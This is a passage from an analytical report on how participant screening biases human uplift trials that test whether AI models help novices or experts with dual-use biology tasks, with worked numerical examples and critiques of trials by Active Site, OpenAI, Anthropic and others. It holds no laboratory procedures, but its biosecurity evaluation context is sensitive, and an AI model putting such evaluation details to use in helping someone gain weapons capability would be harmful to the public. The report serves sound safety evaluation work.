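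If a model adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's success rate, choosing the wrong participants biases the ratio of success rates with and without the model, but not the difference between them.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model triples everyone's odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a person who succeeds 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, a success rate of 25%.

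| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Point uplift | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| People with basic skills | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Intermediates | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 | 1.67 |
| Experts | 85% | 94.4% | 9.4 | 1.11 |

Uplift in percentage points rises with skill and then falls, even though the model multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount. The gain is small for beginners because they still fail most of the time, and small for experts because they have little room to improve. The uplift ratio keeps falling as skill increases.

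Suppose a framework's threshold concerns people with basic skills. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 belong to that group, 400 are intermediates and 300 are experts. Suppose also that a credential screen and a competence screen would each admit 240 of the 300 suitable people, but that the competence screen would keep out more of the others.

| Screen | Basic skills | Intermediates | Experts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Point uplift | Uplift ratio |
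|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Credential | 240 | 144 | 96 | 34% | 51.4% | 17.4 | 1.51 |
| Competence | 240 | 48 | 12 | 17.8% | 34.4% | 16.6 | 1.94 |

With the credential screen, half of the participants have basic skills, 30% are intermediates and 20% are experts. The formula gives

bias = 15 × (0.5 − 1) + 26.7 × 0.3 + 9.4 × 0.2 = 2.4 percentage points,

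which is the difference between the measured 17.4 and the true 15.

So the same screening error overstates the point uplift and understates the uplift ratio. A company would make this model look less worrying than it is by reporting only the ratio, and slightly more worrying than it is by reporting only the point uplift.

The competence screen cuts the share of unsuitable participants from 50% under the credential screen to 20%, but the bias in the point uplift falls only from 2.4 points to 1.6. Under the credential screen, experts gain less than the target group and intermediates gain more, so their effects happen to partly cancel. The competence screen removes nearly all the experts and so loses most of this cancellation. Its advantage is clearer for the ratio, which it understates by 0.56 instead of 0.99.

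Both screens also reject 60 suitable people. This causes no bias in the example because those 60 would have responded to the model like the 240 who were admitted. Rejecting suitable people would cause bias if the screen tended to reject a particular kind, such as those who use chatbots most.

### Why the ratio is further off

The point uplift for a mixed group is the plain average of its members' uplifts. Colnet and colleagues explain that the group's ratio is an average of its members' ratios that gives more weight to people who often succeed without the treatment.

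In the study with the credential screen, experts are only 20% of the participants but account for 17 of the 34 percentage points of success without the model. They therefore get half the weight in the ratio. People with basic skills are half of the participants but get only 15% of the weight:

0.15 × 2.5 + 0.35 × 1.67 + 0.50 × 1.11 = 1.51

A few experts can therefore bias measured uplift a lot. With the competence screen, they are only 4% of participants but still have 19% of the weight.

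Researchers can't avoid the problem by reporting an odds ratio, the factor by which the model multiplies the odds. In the example, the model triples every person's odds, but it multiplies the odds for the whole group in the credential study by only 2.05. Colnet and colleagues describe a similar paradox, in which a hypothetical drug has almost the same odds ratio in men and in women but a noticeably weaker one in the two combined.

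Differences in screening can distort comparisons of uplift ratios from different studies. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial in which Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the worked example, the ratio for the same model drops from 2.5 with a perfect screen to 1.51 with the credential screen. If two companies recruit different people, a gap as large as the one between Anthropic's models may not show which company's model is more dangerous.

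A biased study can also get the right answer by accident. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), a paper about experiments on an educational platform, divides bias into internal and external bias and points out that the two can cancel. Suppose one in seven people in the internet group of the credential study secretly uses the model. That group's success rate rises from 34% to 36.5%, and the uplift in percentage points falls to 14.9, almost the true 15. But the ratio falls to 1.41, even further from the true 2.5.

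### Participants with too little skill

A screen can also be too strict. Suppose researchers want people with basic skills but try so hard to exclude experts that they admit only beginners, who succeed 2% of the time without the model. They would measure a point uplift of 3.8 instead of 15 and a ratio of 2.9 instead of 2.5. The point uplift would be too low and the ratio too high, which is the opposite of the error in the credential study.

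The low percentage-point uplift is a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard for the participants that nearly all of them fail with or without the model. A ceiling effect occurs when the task is so easy that nearly all of them succeed either way. Both differ from eligibility floors and ceilings, which are rules about who may take part. A very low eligibility ceiling makes a floor effect more likely.

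Floor and ceiling effects also make real uplift harder to detect. A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ is the success rate with it.

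| Participants | Success rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% and 5.8% | 409 |
| People with basic skills | 10% and 25% | 97 |
| Intermediates | 40% and 66.7% | 51 |
| Experts | 85% and 94.4% | 158 |

If researchers planned a study with 97 people per group, assuming basic skills, but recruited beginners, they could expect about two successes in the group without the model and six in the group with it. They would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time. A developer might then conclude that the model gives no uplift, even though it would raise the success rate from 10% to 25% among the people with basic skills whom the framework covers.

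*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. The study would then need 164 people per group if they have basic skills, or 693 if they are beginners. The stricter level makes false alarms less likely. But unless the budget grows to cover the extra participants, it also makes the study more likely to miss a real danger, which is arguably the worse mistake in a safety study.

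Only nine of the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed all three core tasks, so its main measure had a floor effect. If a model had tripled the odds of success from the internet group's 6.6%, a trial of that size would have detected the effect only about 55% of the time. The chatbot group did slightly worse than the internet group, so nothing suggests that the trial missed an effect this large, but its main result can't rule out a smaller one.

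The pilot study at Los Alamos had five people per group. On the first attempt, the result was 20% in one group and 60% in the other, and reliably detecting a difference that large takes about 20 people per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges that the pilot lacked the power for significant results, and lists direct observation of how people work with AI among the main benefits of such studies.

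### Does including experts inflate uplift?

Gupta and colleagues cited the risk of "inflating the measured effect" as one reason for excluding experts. Random assignment puts experts in both groups, so they inflate the point uplift only if the model helps them more than it helps the target population.

In the worked example, intermediates raise the measured uplift and experts lower it. The model triples everyone's odds of success, so people who succeed between 10% and 75% of the time on their own gain more than the target group's 15 points, and people who succeed more than 75% of the time gain less. If the credential screen had admitted the 240 suitable people and the 96 experts but no intermediates, the study would have measured an uplift of 13.4 points.

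These experts already succeed 85% of the time, so a model can improve their success rate by at most 15 percentage points, which is what the target group gains. Including them therefore can't inflate uplift measured in percentage points. This is a problem for Amazon's argument, because the more capable experts already are, the less room the model has to improve their results.

The argument is stronger if the model helps skilled people more. They may ask better questions, notice wrong answers and know which suggestions are worth trying. The next table uses the same participants as the credential study but changes how much the model multiplies each group's odds.

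| How much the model multiplies the odds (basic skills, intermediates, experts) | True point uplift and ratio | Measured point uplift and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equally for everyone (3, 3, 3) | 15 and 2.5 | 17.4 and 1.51 |
| More for skilled people (1.5, 3, 6) | 4.3 and 1.43 | 12.6 and 1.37 |
| More for less skilled people (3, 1.5, 1) | 15 and 2.5 | 10.5 and 1.31 |

In the second row, the measured point uplift is nearly three times the true value, as Gupta and colleagues feared. Most of the excess comes from the intermediates, though, and the ratio is still slightly too low. In the third row, both measures are too low, so a developer could overlook a model that is dangerous in the hands of less skilled people.

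Some evidence suggests that the third row is closer to the truth. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of experiments on people working with AI, found that AI helped people a lot when it outperformed them on its own, but not when they outperformed it. If the same is true of individuals within a study, experts should gain less than novices. But the review compared experiments rather than individuals, and the experiments also differed in their tasks. AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision-making tasks. People and AI performed more alike on tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to writing a plan.

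Amazon measured scores rather than success rates, but the argument still fails. The pass mark in the main test, 10% of a score's range, is about one point on the study's 11-point scales. Suppose non-experts gain 1.2 points from the model, and experts, whose plans are already nearly perfect, gain 0.3. A study of non-experts alone would exceed the mark. If a quarter of the participants were experts, the average gain would be 0.98 points, just short of the mark, so including experts would hide material uplift. The second comparison, between the two versions of the crossover group's plans, has the same problem, because an expert's existing knowledge improves both versions.

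Amazon's argument is right about two of the study's other tests, which have no comparison group. One counted how often specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level, and experts may get better instruction because they ask better questions. The other averaged specialists' estimates of how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed and compared the result with a fixed cut-off based on past cases. For biology, one of these averages was 7% and the cut-off was 26%. If 40% of participants had been experts whose plans were rated 60% with or without the model, the average would have risen to 28% and passed the cut-off because of who wrote the plans.

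Even so, Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model provides uplift only if it passes all the tests, including the main one. If experts inflated scores on the tests that lack a comparison group, those scores alone would therefore not produce a false finding of uplift. The better reason to exclude experts, which Gupta and colleagues also give, is that the frameworks are about people who aren't experts.

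### Skill at using AI

Two people who know equally little biology may differ a great deal in how well they use a chatbot. The formula so far ignores this difference, because it assumes that people with the same baseline competence get the same help from the model. If uplift also depends on AI skill, the participants have to match the target population on both AI skill and baseline competence.

Researchers who screen participants for biology knowledge may learn little about how well those participants use AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a pilot study of people making forecasts, found that cognitive ability predicted how accurate people were alone but not who did well with AI. Curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another's perspective mattered more. People who used AI in one particular way did worse than both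 the AI alone and people without it, so uplift may be negative for some users. The study was small and did not involve biology, but it is a reason not to assume that a general ability test also measures skill with AI.

The kind of task probably matters too. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI reduced consultants' accuracy by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants who questioned and amended its suggestions did better. According to the review, ambiguous tasks demand more skill and familiarity with AI than clear ones. Differences in AI skill may therefore matter less for following a standard laboratory procedure than for working out why it failed.

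To see how large the effect could be, suppose that every participant has the right baseline competence and succeeds 10% of the time without the model. The model multiplies the odds of success by 5 for people who are good at using AI, which raises their success rate to 35.7%, and by 1.5 for everyone else, which raises theirs to 14.3%. If half of the target population is good at using AI, the true uplift is again 15 points.

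| Share of participants who are good at using AI | Success with the model | Point uplift | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4% | 6.4 | 1.64 |
| 50% (same as the target population) | 25% | 15 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 33.6% | 23.6 | 3.36 |

With these invented numbers, a perfect screen for biology still leaves an error of 8.6 points in either direction, compared with 2.4 points from the faulty credential screen. The point uplift and the ratio are now either both too high or both too low, because AI skill changes only the results of the people who have the model.

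Researchers often balance AI skill across groups, and Gupta and colleagues tried to do so with chatbot experience. Balancing keeps the comparison fair, but Imai and colleagues show that it has no effect on sample selection error. If 90% of each group is good with AI, the groups are balanced, but the study still measures 23.6 points of uplift.

Training participants has a similar limit. The four-hour introduction in the trial by Hong and colleagues covered how to write prompts and deal with made-up answers, without using examples from the study. It probably narrowed the differences between participants, but whether it made them more like real attackers depends on how much practice attackers have. Four hours is more practice than an attacker who has never opened a chatbot would have, but less than one who has used a chatbot every day for a year.

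The right level of AI skill also depends on when the threat is assumed to occur. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that studies tend to confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A study of today's typical users may measure current uplift accurately but still underestimate the uplift a developer should plan for.

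### Noisy pre-tests and before-and-after comparisons

Using competence screen scores as a baseline overstates uplift when a study admits people because they scored badly. In this design, researchers test participants again after they have worked with the model and count the improvement over the screening score as uplift.

The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average the next time. Some people get a very low score on a test partly because they were tired or guessed badly, so they will probably score higher if they take it again. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* notes that this can happen whenever a study admits only people who score beyond a set limit.

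The 100-point test in the earlier example had an average of 50, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.84. If a study accepts everyone who scores below 40 on it, those participants will average 31 on the test, but their true scores will average 34. On an equivalent test a week later, they will score about 3 points higher on average without having learned anything. With a reliability of 0.64, they would score about 7 points higher.

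Suppose the model adds 5 points. With the more reliable test, the participants go from 31 to 39, which looks like a gain of 8. A study that requires a minimum score understates the gain instead. People who score above 60 average 69 on the screening test but have true scores of about 66, so a real gain of 5 points looks like a gain of 2.

A randomised comparison group solves this. People without the model also rise from 31 to 34, so comparing their 34 with the model group's 39 gives the correct uplift of 5 points. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, researchers can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme. Researchers who can't have such a group can test participants again after admitting them and use only that second score as the baseline. The crossover group in Amazon's study did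 not have this particular problem because the researchers hadn't chosen its members by their first-day scores.

Regression to the mean can also create a false moderator, a characteristic that only appears to change the size of the uplift. Suppose a study admits everyone, gives them all a useless model and splits them at a pre-test score of 50. On the next test, the low scorers will rise by about 2 points and the high scorers will fall by about 2, so the model will seem to help less skilled people and harm more skilled ones. Comparing people with and without the model within each half would show that it had no effect.

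Finally, a noisy pre-test makes the people selected as novices look less skilled than they are, even in a randomised study. *Regressive research*, a paper on experiments about unconscious thinking, considers the extreme case in which a test is no better than a coin toss, so the people labelled "unaware" are no different from anyone else. Similarly, if researchers used a worthless biology quiz to select novices, the group would have low scores but be as skilled as the other applicants. The study would then measure the average uplift for all applicants, even if the report described it as uplift for novices.

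### Which way each error pushes the result

The first three rows of this table use the worked example's assumptions that the model triples everyone's odds and that the target population succeeds 10% of the time without the model. The last two rows apply to studies that use the screening score as the baseline and have no comparison group.

| Screening error | Point uplift | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
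| Admits intermediates, who succeed 10% to 75% of the time without the model | Too high | Too low |
| Admits experts, who succeed more than 75% of the time without it | Too low | Too low |
| Admits only beginners, who succeed less than 10% of the time without it | Too low, and harder to detect | Too high |
| Admits people who are better at using AI than the target population | Too high | Too high |
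| Admits people who are worse at using AI than the target population | Too low | Too low |
| Rejects suitable people who would respond like those it admits | No bias, but fewer participants | No bias, but fewer participants |
| Sets a maximum score on a noisy pre-test | Too high | Too high |
| Sets a minimum score on a noisy pre-test | Too low | Too low |

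## What trials show about uplift and baseline competence

The worked examples relied on an assumption about how uplift changes with baseline competence, and that assumption determined the direction of each bias. Few trials have measured this relationship, and most of them recruited people at only one skill level.

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues report a trial that Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran with 153 novices. Chatbots did not improve success on the trial's main measure (5.2% with them, 6.6% without), but cell-culture success was 68.8% with them and 55.3% without.

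Those figures include 25 people who left early or missed too many of the 39 sessions. Among the 64 people in each group who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with the chatbots and 62.5% without them, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment is slightly risky, because the chatbots could have influenced who kept coming.

The chatbots also seem to have helped people make partial progress. When the researchers split the tasks into steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step but one. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio below 1 would mean the chatbots made people perform worse, so a modest benefit is likely but not certain.

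Nobody knew how competent novices would be. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without the chatbots and 40.4% with them, while outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. According to METR, people had disagreed sharply about novices' baseline ability, and the trial provides a figure for planning later studies.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little statistical power on its main measure. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The 73% is higher than the earlier estimate of 55% mainly because they tested only for improvement, while the earlier estimate also allowed for harm.

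### The pipetting gate

Participants took the trial's pipetting test after random assignment, so the chatbot group could use the chatbots to prepare. Staff first required errors of no more than 5%, but accepted up to 10% from the second day. After ten days they let everyone move on, and people who still hadn't passed could keep trying.

The chatbots did help people with this test. Half of the chatbot group met the original standard within about two days, compared with three days for the internet group. Those who succeeded typically needed five attempts in the chatbot group and eight in the internet group. By the end of the trial, 82% of the chatbot group and 78% of the internet group had met the standard.

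The gate caused no selection bias in the main results, because everyone eventually got through it and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. It may have given the chatbot group a small head start, so some of the uplift in cell culture could come from the chatbot's help with pipetting.

Participants could attempt one of the core tasks only after succeeding at cell culture, which 53 people in the chatbot group and 42 in the internet group did. Of these, 14 and 9 respectively completed the later task. The uplift ratio is 1.54 among all participants, but 1.23 among those who succeeded at cell culture. Much of the apparent uplift on the later task may therefore have come from help with cell culture. The lower ratio isn't a reliable estimate either, because the extra people who succeeded at cell culture with a chatbot's help may have been weaker.

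### Which novices gained most

Hong and colleagues looked for moderators only in the cell-culture results, because too few people completed the harder tasks. The table shows how the odds of success differed for someone one standard deviation higher on each characteristic, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the results of testing whether the characteristic changed the chatbots' effect.

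| Characteristic | Internet group | Chatbot group | P value for a change in the chatbots' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 (1.11 to 3.44) | 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 1.21 (0.75 to 1.95) | 0.82 (0.50 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior chatbot experience | 1.35 (0.84 to 2.17) | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.31) | 0.12 |

Nonverbal reasoning was the only one of these that clearly predicted success. If an average person in the internet group had a 55% chance of success, someone one standard deviation better at reasoning would have had about a 71% chance. The relationship just missed statistical significance in the chatbot group, but the two groups' estimates (1.84 for chatbot, 1.95 for internet) are too close to be evidence that reasoning matters less with a chatbot.

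People with more experience of biology or chatbots did slightly better than others in the internet group and slightly worse in the chatbot group. Chance could easily have produced this pattern, but taken at face value, it means the least experienced people gained most from the chatbot.

The reasoning result also has weaknesses. Participants took the test at the end of the study, and only 127 of them have a score. The missing people probably include many who dropped out. Those who took the test were novices at laboratory work, but they averaged about 115, higher than roughly five in six people in the general population, whose average is 100.

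The measure of biology experience also covered only five kinds of laboratory work. Participants rated their experience of each, for a maximum total of 30 points, and the groups averaged 4.4 and 5.0. Pipetting supplied about half of those points. Experience of cell culture averaged only about half a point out of six, because the eligibility rule had excluded nearly everyone with much of it. The trial therefore tested whether a little general laboratory experience changed the chatbots' effect on cell culture, but could not test whether experience of cell culture did.

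### Why a moderator could still exist

A trial needs far more people to detect a moderator than to detect overall uplift. Suppose the researchers had split the participants into a more experienced half and a less experienced half. Each half's uplift estimate would have twice the variance of the overall estimate, because it would draw on half as many people. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference would have four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting that difference would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

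For cell culture, the chatbots' effect on success rates would have had to differ between the two halves by about 44 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An example would be a 35-point increase in one half and a 9-point decrease in the other.

The published intervals are just as wide. Overall, the chatbots multiplied the odds of succeeding at cell culture by about 1.8. The next table combines that figure with the interval for each moderator. Each cell gives the multiplier for people one standard deviation below average, then for those one above.

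| Characteristic | Best estimate | One end of the interval | Other end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.9 and 1.7 | 4.6 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 4.0 |
| Prior biology experience | 2.6 and 1.2 | 5.2 and 0.6 | 1.3 and 2.4 |
| Prior chatbot experience | 3.1 and 1.0 | 6.4 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.1 |

The trial failed to find a difference in the chatbots' effect by biology experience (P = 0.27), but this doesn't rule one out. The data are compatible with chatbots that greatly help the least experienced and hinder the most experienced, and also with chatbots that help experienced people more.

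These tests also concern odds. Even if the chatbots multiplied everyone's odds of success by exactly 1.8, uplift in percentage points would still depend substantially on baseline competence, as in the example where a model tripled everyone's odds. Someone with a 55% chance would gain about 14 points, while someone with a 7% chance would gain about 5.

### Who counted as a novice

The trial's summary of participants doesn't match its education table. According to the summary, 50% came from biological sciences, 32% from other STEM fields and 18% from the humanities or other subjects, which puts 82% in STEM. The table lists 134 of the 153 participants (88%) in STEM, 10 in other or interdisciplinary fields and 9 with no recorded answer. Even if all nine studied non-STEM subjects, only 12% of participants would be outside STEM.

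Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have classified subjects such as psychology in two ways. The number of participants from outside STEM could be about 28 or as low as 10. Either number is too small to give a useful separate result. The table doesn't separate biology from other sciences, so readers can't use it to confirm that half the participants studied biology.

Only 22 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree. Most of the others were still studying for one. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, so the trial mostly tested people who were at least a year away from that level. By chance, 12 of the 15 people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree were assigned to the chatbot group. If a degree helps with laboratory work, this imbalance would have made the chatbots look slightly more helpful than they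 were.

### Novices against experts on biology tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured uplift on work that people can do at a computer. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, hours to work on each, and a choice of several leading models.

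The study describes novices with the models as "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a point uplift of about 12 percentage points and an uplift ratio of about 3.4.

Experts had already taken four of the tests with the internet but no AI, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

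However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time. No expert used a model, so the study can't show whether experts would have gained more or less than novices. It is relevant to whether a beginner with a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons involves a similar question about a team.

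The researchers classed people as novices by their own accounts of their backgrounds and divided them into two cohorts:

- Ten people from non-STEM backgrounds took the written and multiple-choice tests. They alternated between working with the models and without them.
- Forty-seven people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and long design tasks. Each typically did one task, either with the models or without them.

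Comparing the cohorts can't show whether a technical background increases uplift, because they had no task in common and any difference could come from the tasks. Uplift varied widely by task even within the STEM cohort, whose members had similar backgrounds. On one coding task, the average score was 77.8% with the models and 16.7% without, an uplift of about 61 points. On another coding task, everybody scored zero. On the long design task, the average was about 5 points lower with the models (53.4%) than without (58.2%), perhaps because the researchers gave every participant the most useful paper in advance.

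The cohorts' designs also differ. An unusually able person raised scores in both conditions in the non-STEM cohort, but only in their assigned condition in the STEM cohort. With about 15 people per task, a few such people could affect the results considerably.

The labels were not strict either. The ten "non-STEM" participants included one who was studying for a computer science degree and one who had studied computer networking. Some participants in both cohorts had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. They may have been better at using AI than the people a framework describes, which would raise measured uplift. Even so, novices with models often scored lower than a model working alone. On one set of practical biology questions, they scored 42.2% and a model alone 60.5%.

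These uplifts look much larger than those in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that text may be a poor way to convey manual technique. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The type of task therefore explains at least part of the difference, and we can learn little from the two trials about how baseline competence affects uplift.

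### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI published an early study in January 2024 that gave the same tasks to people with two levels of training. Fifty participants had PhDs in biology, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some people in each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The researchers scored the written answers on a 10-point scale.

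| Participants | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

The PhDs gained more on both measures, which fits the idea that skilled people get more out of a model. But none of the gains was statistically significant, and the difference between them is even less certain. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and the PhDs and students were each split in half, the 0.63-point difference in accuracy gains would have a standard error of 0.8, so the students might actually have gained more. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.63 would take more than 300 people in each of the four groups.

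GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. Trusting it may have been riskier than trusting a model today for a student who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The study is useful mainly as a precedent for testing two kinds of people side by side.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has tested both novices and trained biologists, but in separate trials. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models as novice studies. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

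Later trials recruited biologists with PhD-level training. Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 1.97 on a written virology task in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with a model averaged 64% of the available marks on a similar task, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. This is an uplift of 27 percentage points and a ratio of 1.73. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

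People with PhDs can evidently gain a lot. This is consistent with the argument that experts have little room to improve, because these participants had advanced credentials but only middling baseline competence at the task, earning 37% of the marks unaided. If a study had described them only as "experts", readers might have expected a ceiling effect that the scores rule out.

The uplift ratio of 2.53 in the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence that novices gain more than PhDs, because the trials used different models, tasks and scoring. The ratio also tends to fall as baseline competence rises, even when a model improves everyone's odds equally.

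### Are novices interchangeable?

Researchers who favour novice trials often point out that novices are easy to find and roughly interchangeable. People who have never grown cells seem much alike, whereas a biologist three years past her PhD and a professor with twenty years of experience are both experts but have very different skills.

The participants in Active Site's trial differed in background and in how they used chatbots. Their education ranged from a high-school diploma to a master's degree. On the six-point scale for pipetting experience, the middle half of participants spanned four points. In the chatbot group, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that chatbots process), and 40% never uploaded a picture.

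Participants who finished one of the two harder core tasks were also more likely to finish the other. Anyone who finished both had completed all three core tasks, because one of the harder tasks required success at cell culture first. Among the 64 regular attenders in the internet group, 14 people finished one of the harder tasks and 9 finished the other. If the two successes were unrelated, about 2 people would have finished both, but 5 did. In the chatbot group, 12 people finished one and 13 finished the other, so between 2 and 3 would be expected to finish both by chance, and 4 did.

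The numbers are small, but about twice as many people finished both tasks as would be expected by chance. The statistical analysis by Hong and colleagues also predicted results much better when each participant had an individual skill level than when everyone in a group was treated alike. Some novices were better at this work than others, and the two-week limit on experience did not remove the difference.

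These differences matter when researchers apply the result to a target population, though they don't make the comparison between the groups unfair. The novices' average mostly reflects young science students with high reasoning scores, and people elsewhere who meet the same two-week rule could succeed far more or less often.

### Novices or people with training

The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, and only 0.2 of them, on average, would be among its 200,000 biology PhDs. If a model raised everyone's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would add as many expected successful attacks as raising the PhDs' chance by 15 points. A tiny uplift among novices could matter as much as a large one among experts, though no trial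 of ordinary size could detect the novices' uplift.

Others argue that people with some training are the greater danger. They can ask precise questions, notice mistakes and carry out a procedure, so a model may supply whatever they still lack. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at an American biodefence laboratory. On this view, trained people will reach a dangerous level of ability before novices do, and a company that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning too late.

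That claim is about the ability people reach with the model, which is different from uplift. A specialist who is dangerous with a model may have been nearly as dangerous without it. Trained people give an early warning about the model only if it supplied something they lacked. Researchers would therefore need to know the participants' baseline competence, which a PhD alone doesn't establish.

The evidence doesn't settle whether people with more or less experience gain more from AI. In OpenAI's trial, PhDs gained more than students. In Active Site's trial of novices, the least experienced may have gained most. Chance could explain either result. The frameworks don't require a single answer, because Anthropic has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for well-resourced teams. A trial of novices can inform the first threshold but would be weak evidence about the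 second.

Trials of trained people will be harder to run than trials of novices. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. It recommends piloting such trials now. Even the novice trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, though most of the cost was fixed and adding another AI model would be cheap. Active Site suggests extending its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students. If these participants attempted the same tasks as the novices, with and without the same models, researchers could compare uplift at two levels of competence.

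## Combining credentials and tests in one study design

To compare uplift at several skill levels, researchers have to find people at each level and tell them apart. They can find people cheaply through credentials, then use tests to distinguish their skill levels more accurately. If a study uses both, its designers still have to decide which one determines who gets in.

### Three designs

In a test-to-admit design, researchers use records to find likely applicants and a test to choose among them. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a study of people taking short courses with AI, used this design. Candidates submitted academic résumés and took a screening test on the course subject. Before the lessons began, those admitted took a timed test of what they already knew. Using a separate test as the baseline avoids the problem of regression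 to the mean.

Testing can cost very little, although a test as short as one question is crude. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a trial of AI tutoring, used a single online question to find people who could not yet set up a basic kind of equation. It paid the 470 people who answered correctly $1 each and excluded them. The final sample had 400 people.

In a test-to-measure design, researchers admit participants based on their records, then test everyone admitted without excluding anyone for their score. Gupta and colleagues could have done this by giving their 527 participants a short test before dividing them into groups. The trial by Hong and colleagues came close, but its participants took the reasoning test at the end.

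In a banded design, researchers admit people with a wide range of backgrounds, sort them into bands by test score, and randomly assign people within each band. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers tried to recruit evenly across four groups with high or low knowledge of building energy and high or low skill with AI. However, they relied on self-ratings, and their knowledge questions included whether someone was responsible for paying utility bills, which doesn't show that the person understands a heating system. They argue that people's beliefs about their own skill shape how they use AI, which is plausible, but a safety threshold concerns what people can achieve.

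The table uses invented figures to compare the designs for a study that needs 200 people with basic skills, half of whom use the model. Testing costs $50 per person, and the main study costs $2,000 per participant. Half of the people with suitable records have basic skills. In a broad intake, 30% have basic skills and another 20% are highly skilled.

| Design | People tested | Participants | Total cost | Bias |
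|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-admit | 400 | 200 | $420,000 | Small if the test is reliable |
| Test-to-measure | 400 | 400 | $820,000 | Possibly large in the overall average, smaller if researchers report results by score |
| Banded, with 200 people in each of three bands | 1,000 | 600 | $1,250,000 | Small within each band; the overall average depends on how researchers weight the bands |

Testing accounts for less than 5% of the cost in every design. The test-to-admit design is the cheapest because it removes unsuitable people before the expensive part of the study, but researchers learn nothing about the people they reject. If the company later changes its framework to cover less skilled people, it will need a new study, whereas with the banded design it may only need to recalculate the average.

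The cost gap may be smaller in practice, since most of Active Site's trial costs were fixed. Still, 600 participants would be a lot for this field. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners was 110.

A pre-test can also reduce the number of participants a study needs, because researchers can adjust the results for differences in starting skill. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.4 with later performance, the adjustment reduces the required sample by about 16% (0.4²). The reduction is smaller in a test-to-admit design, because admitted participants have similar scores.

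### Averaging the bands

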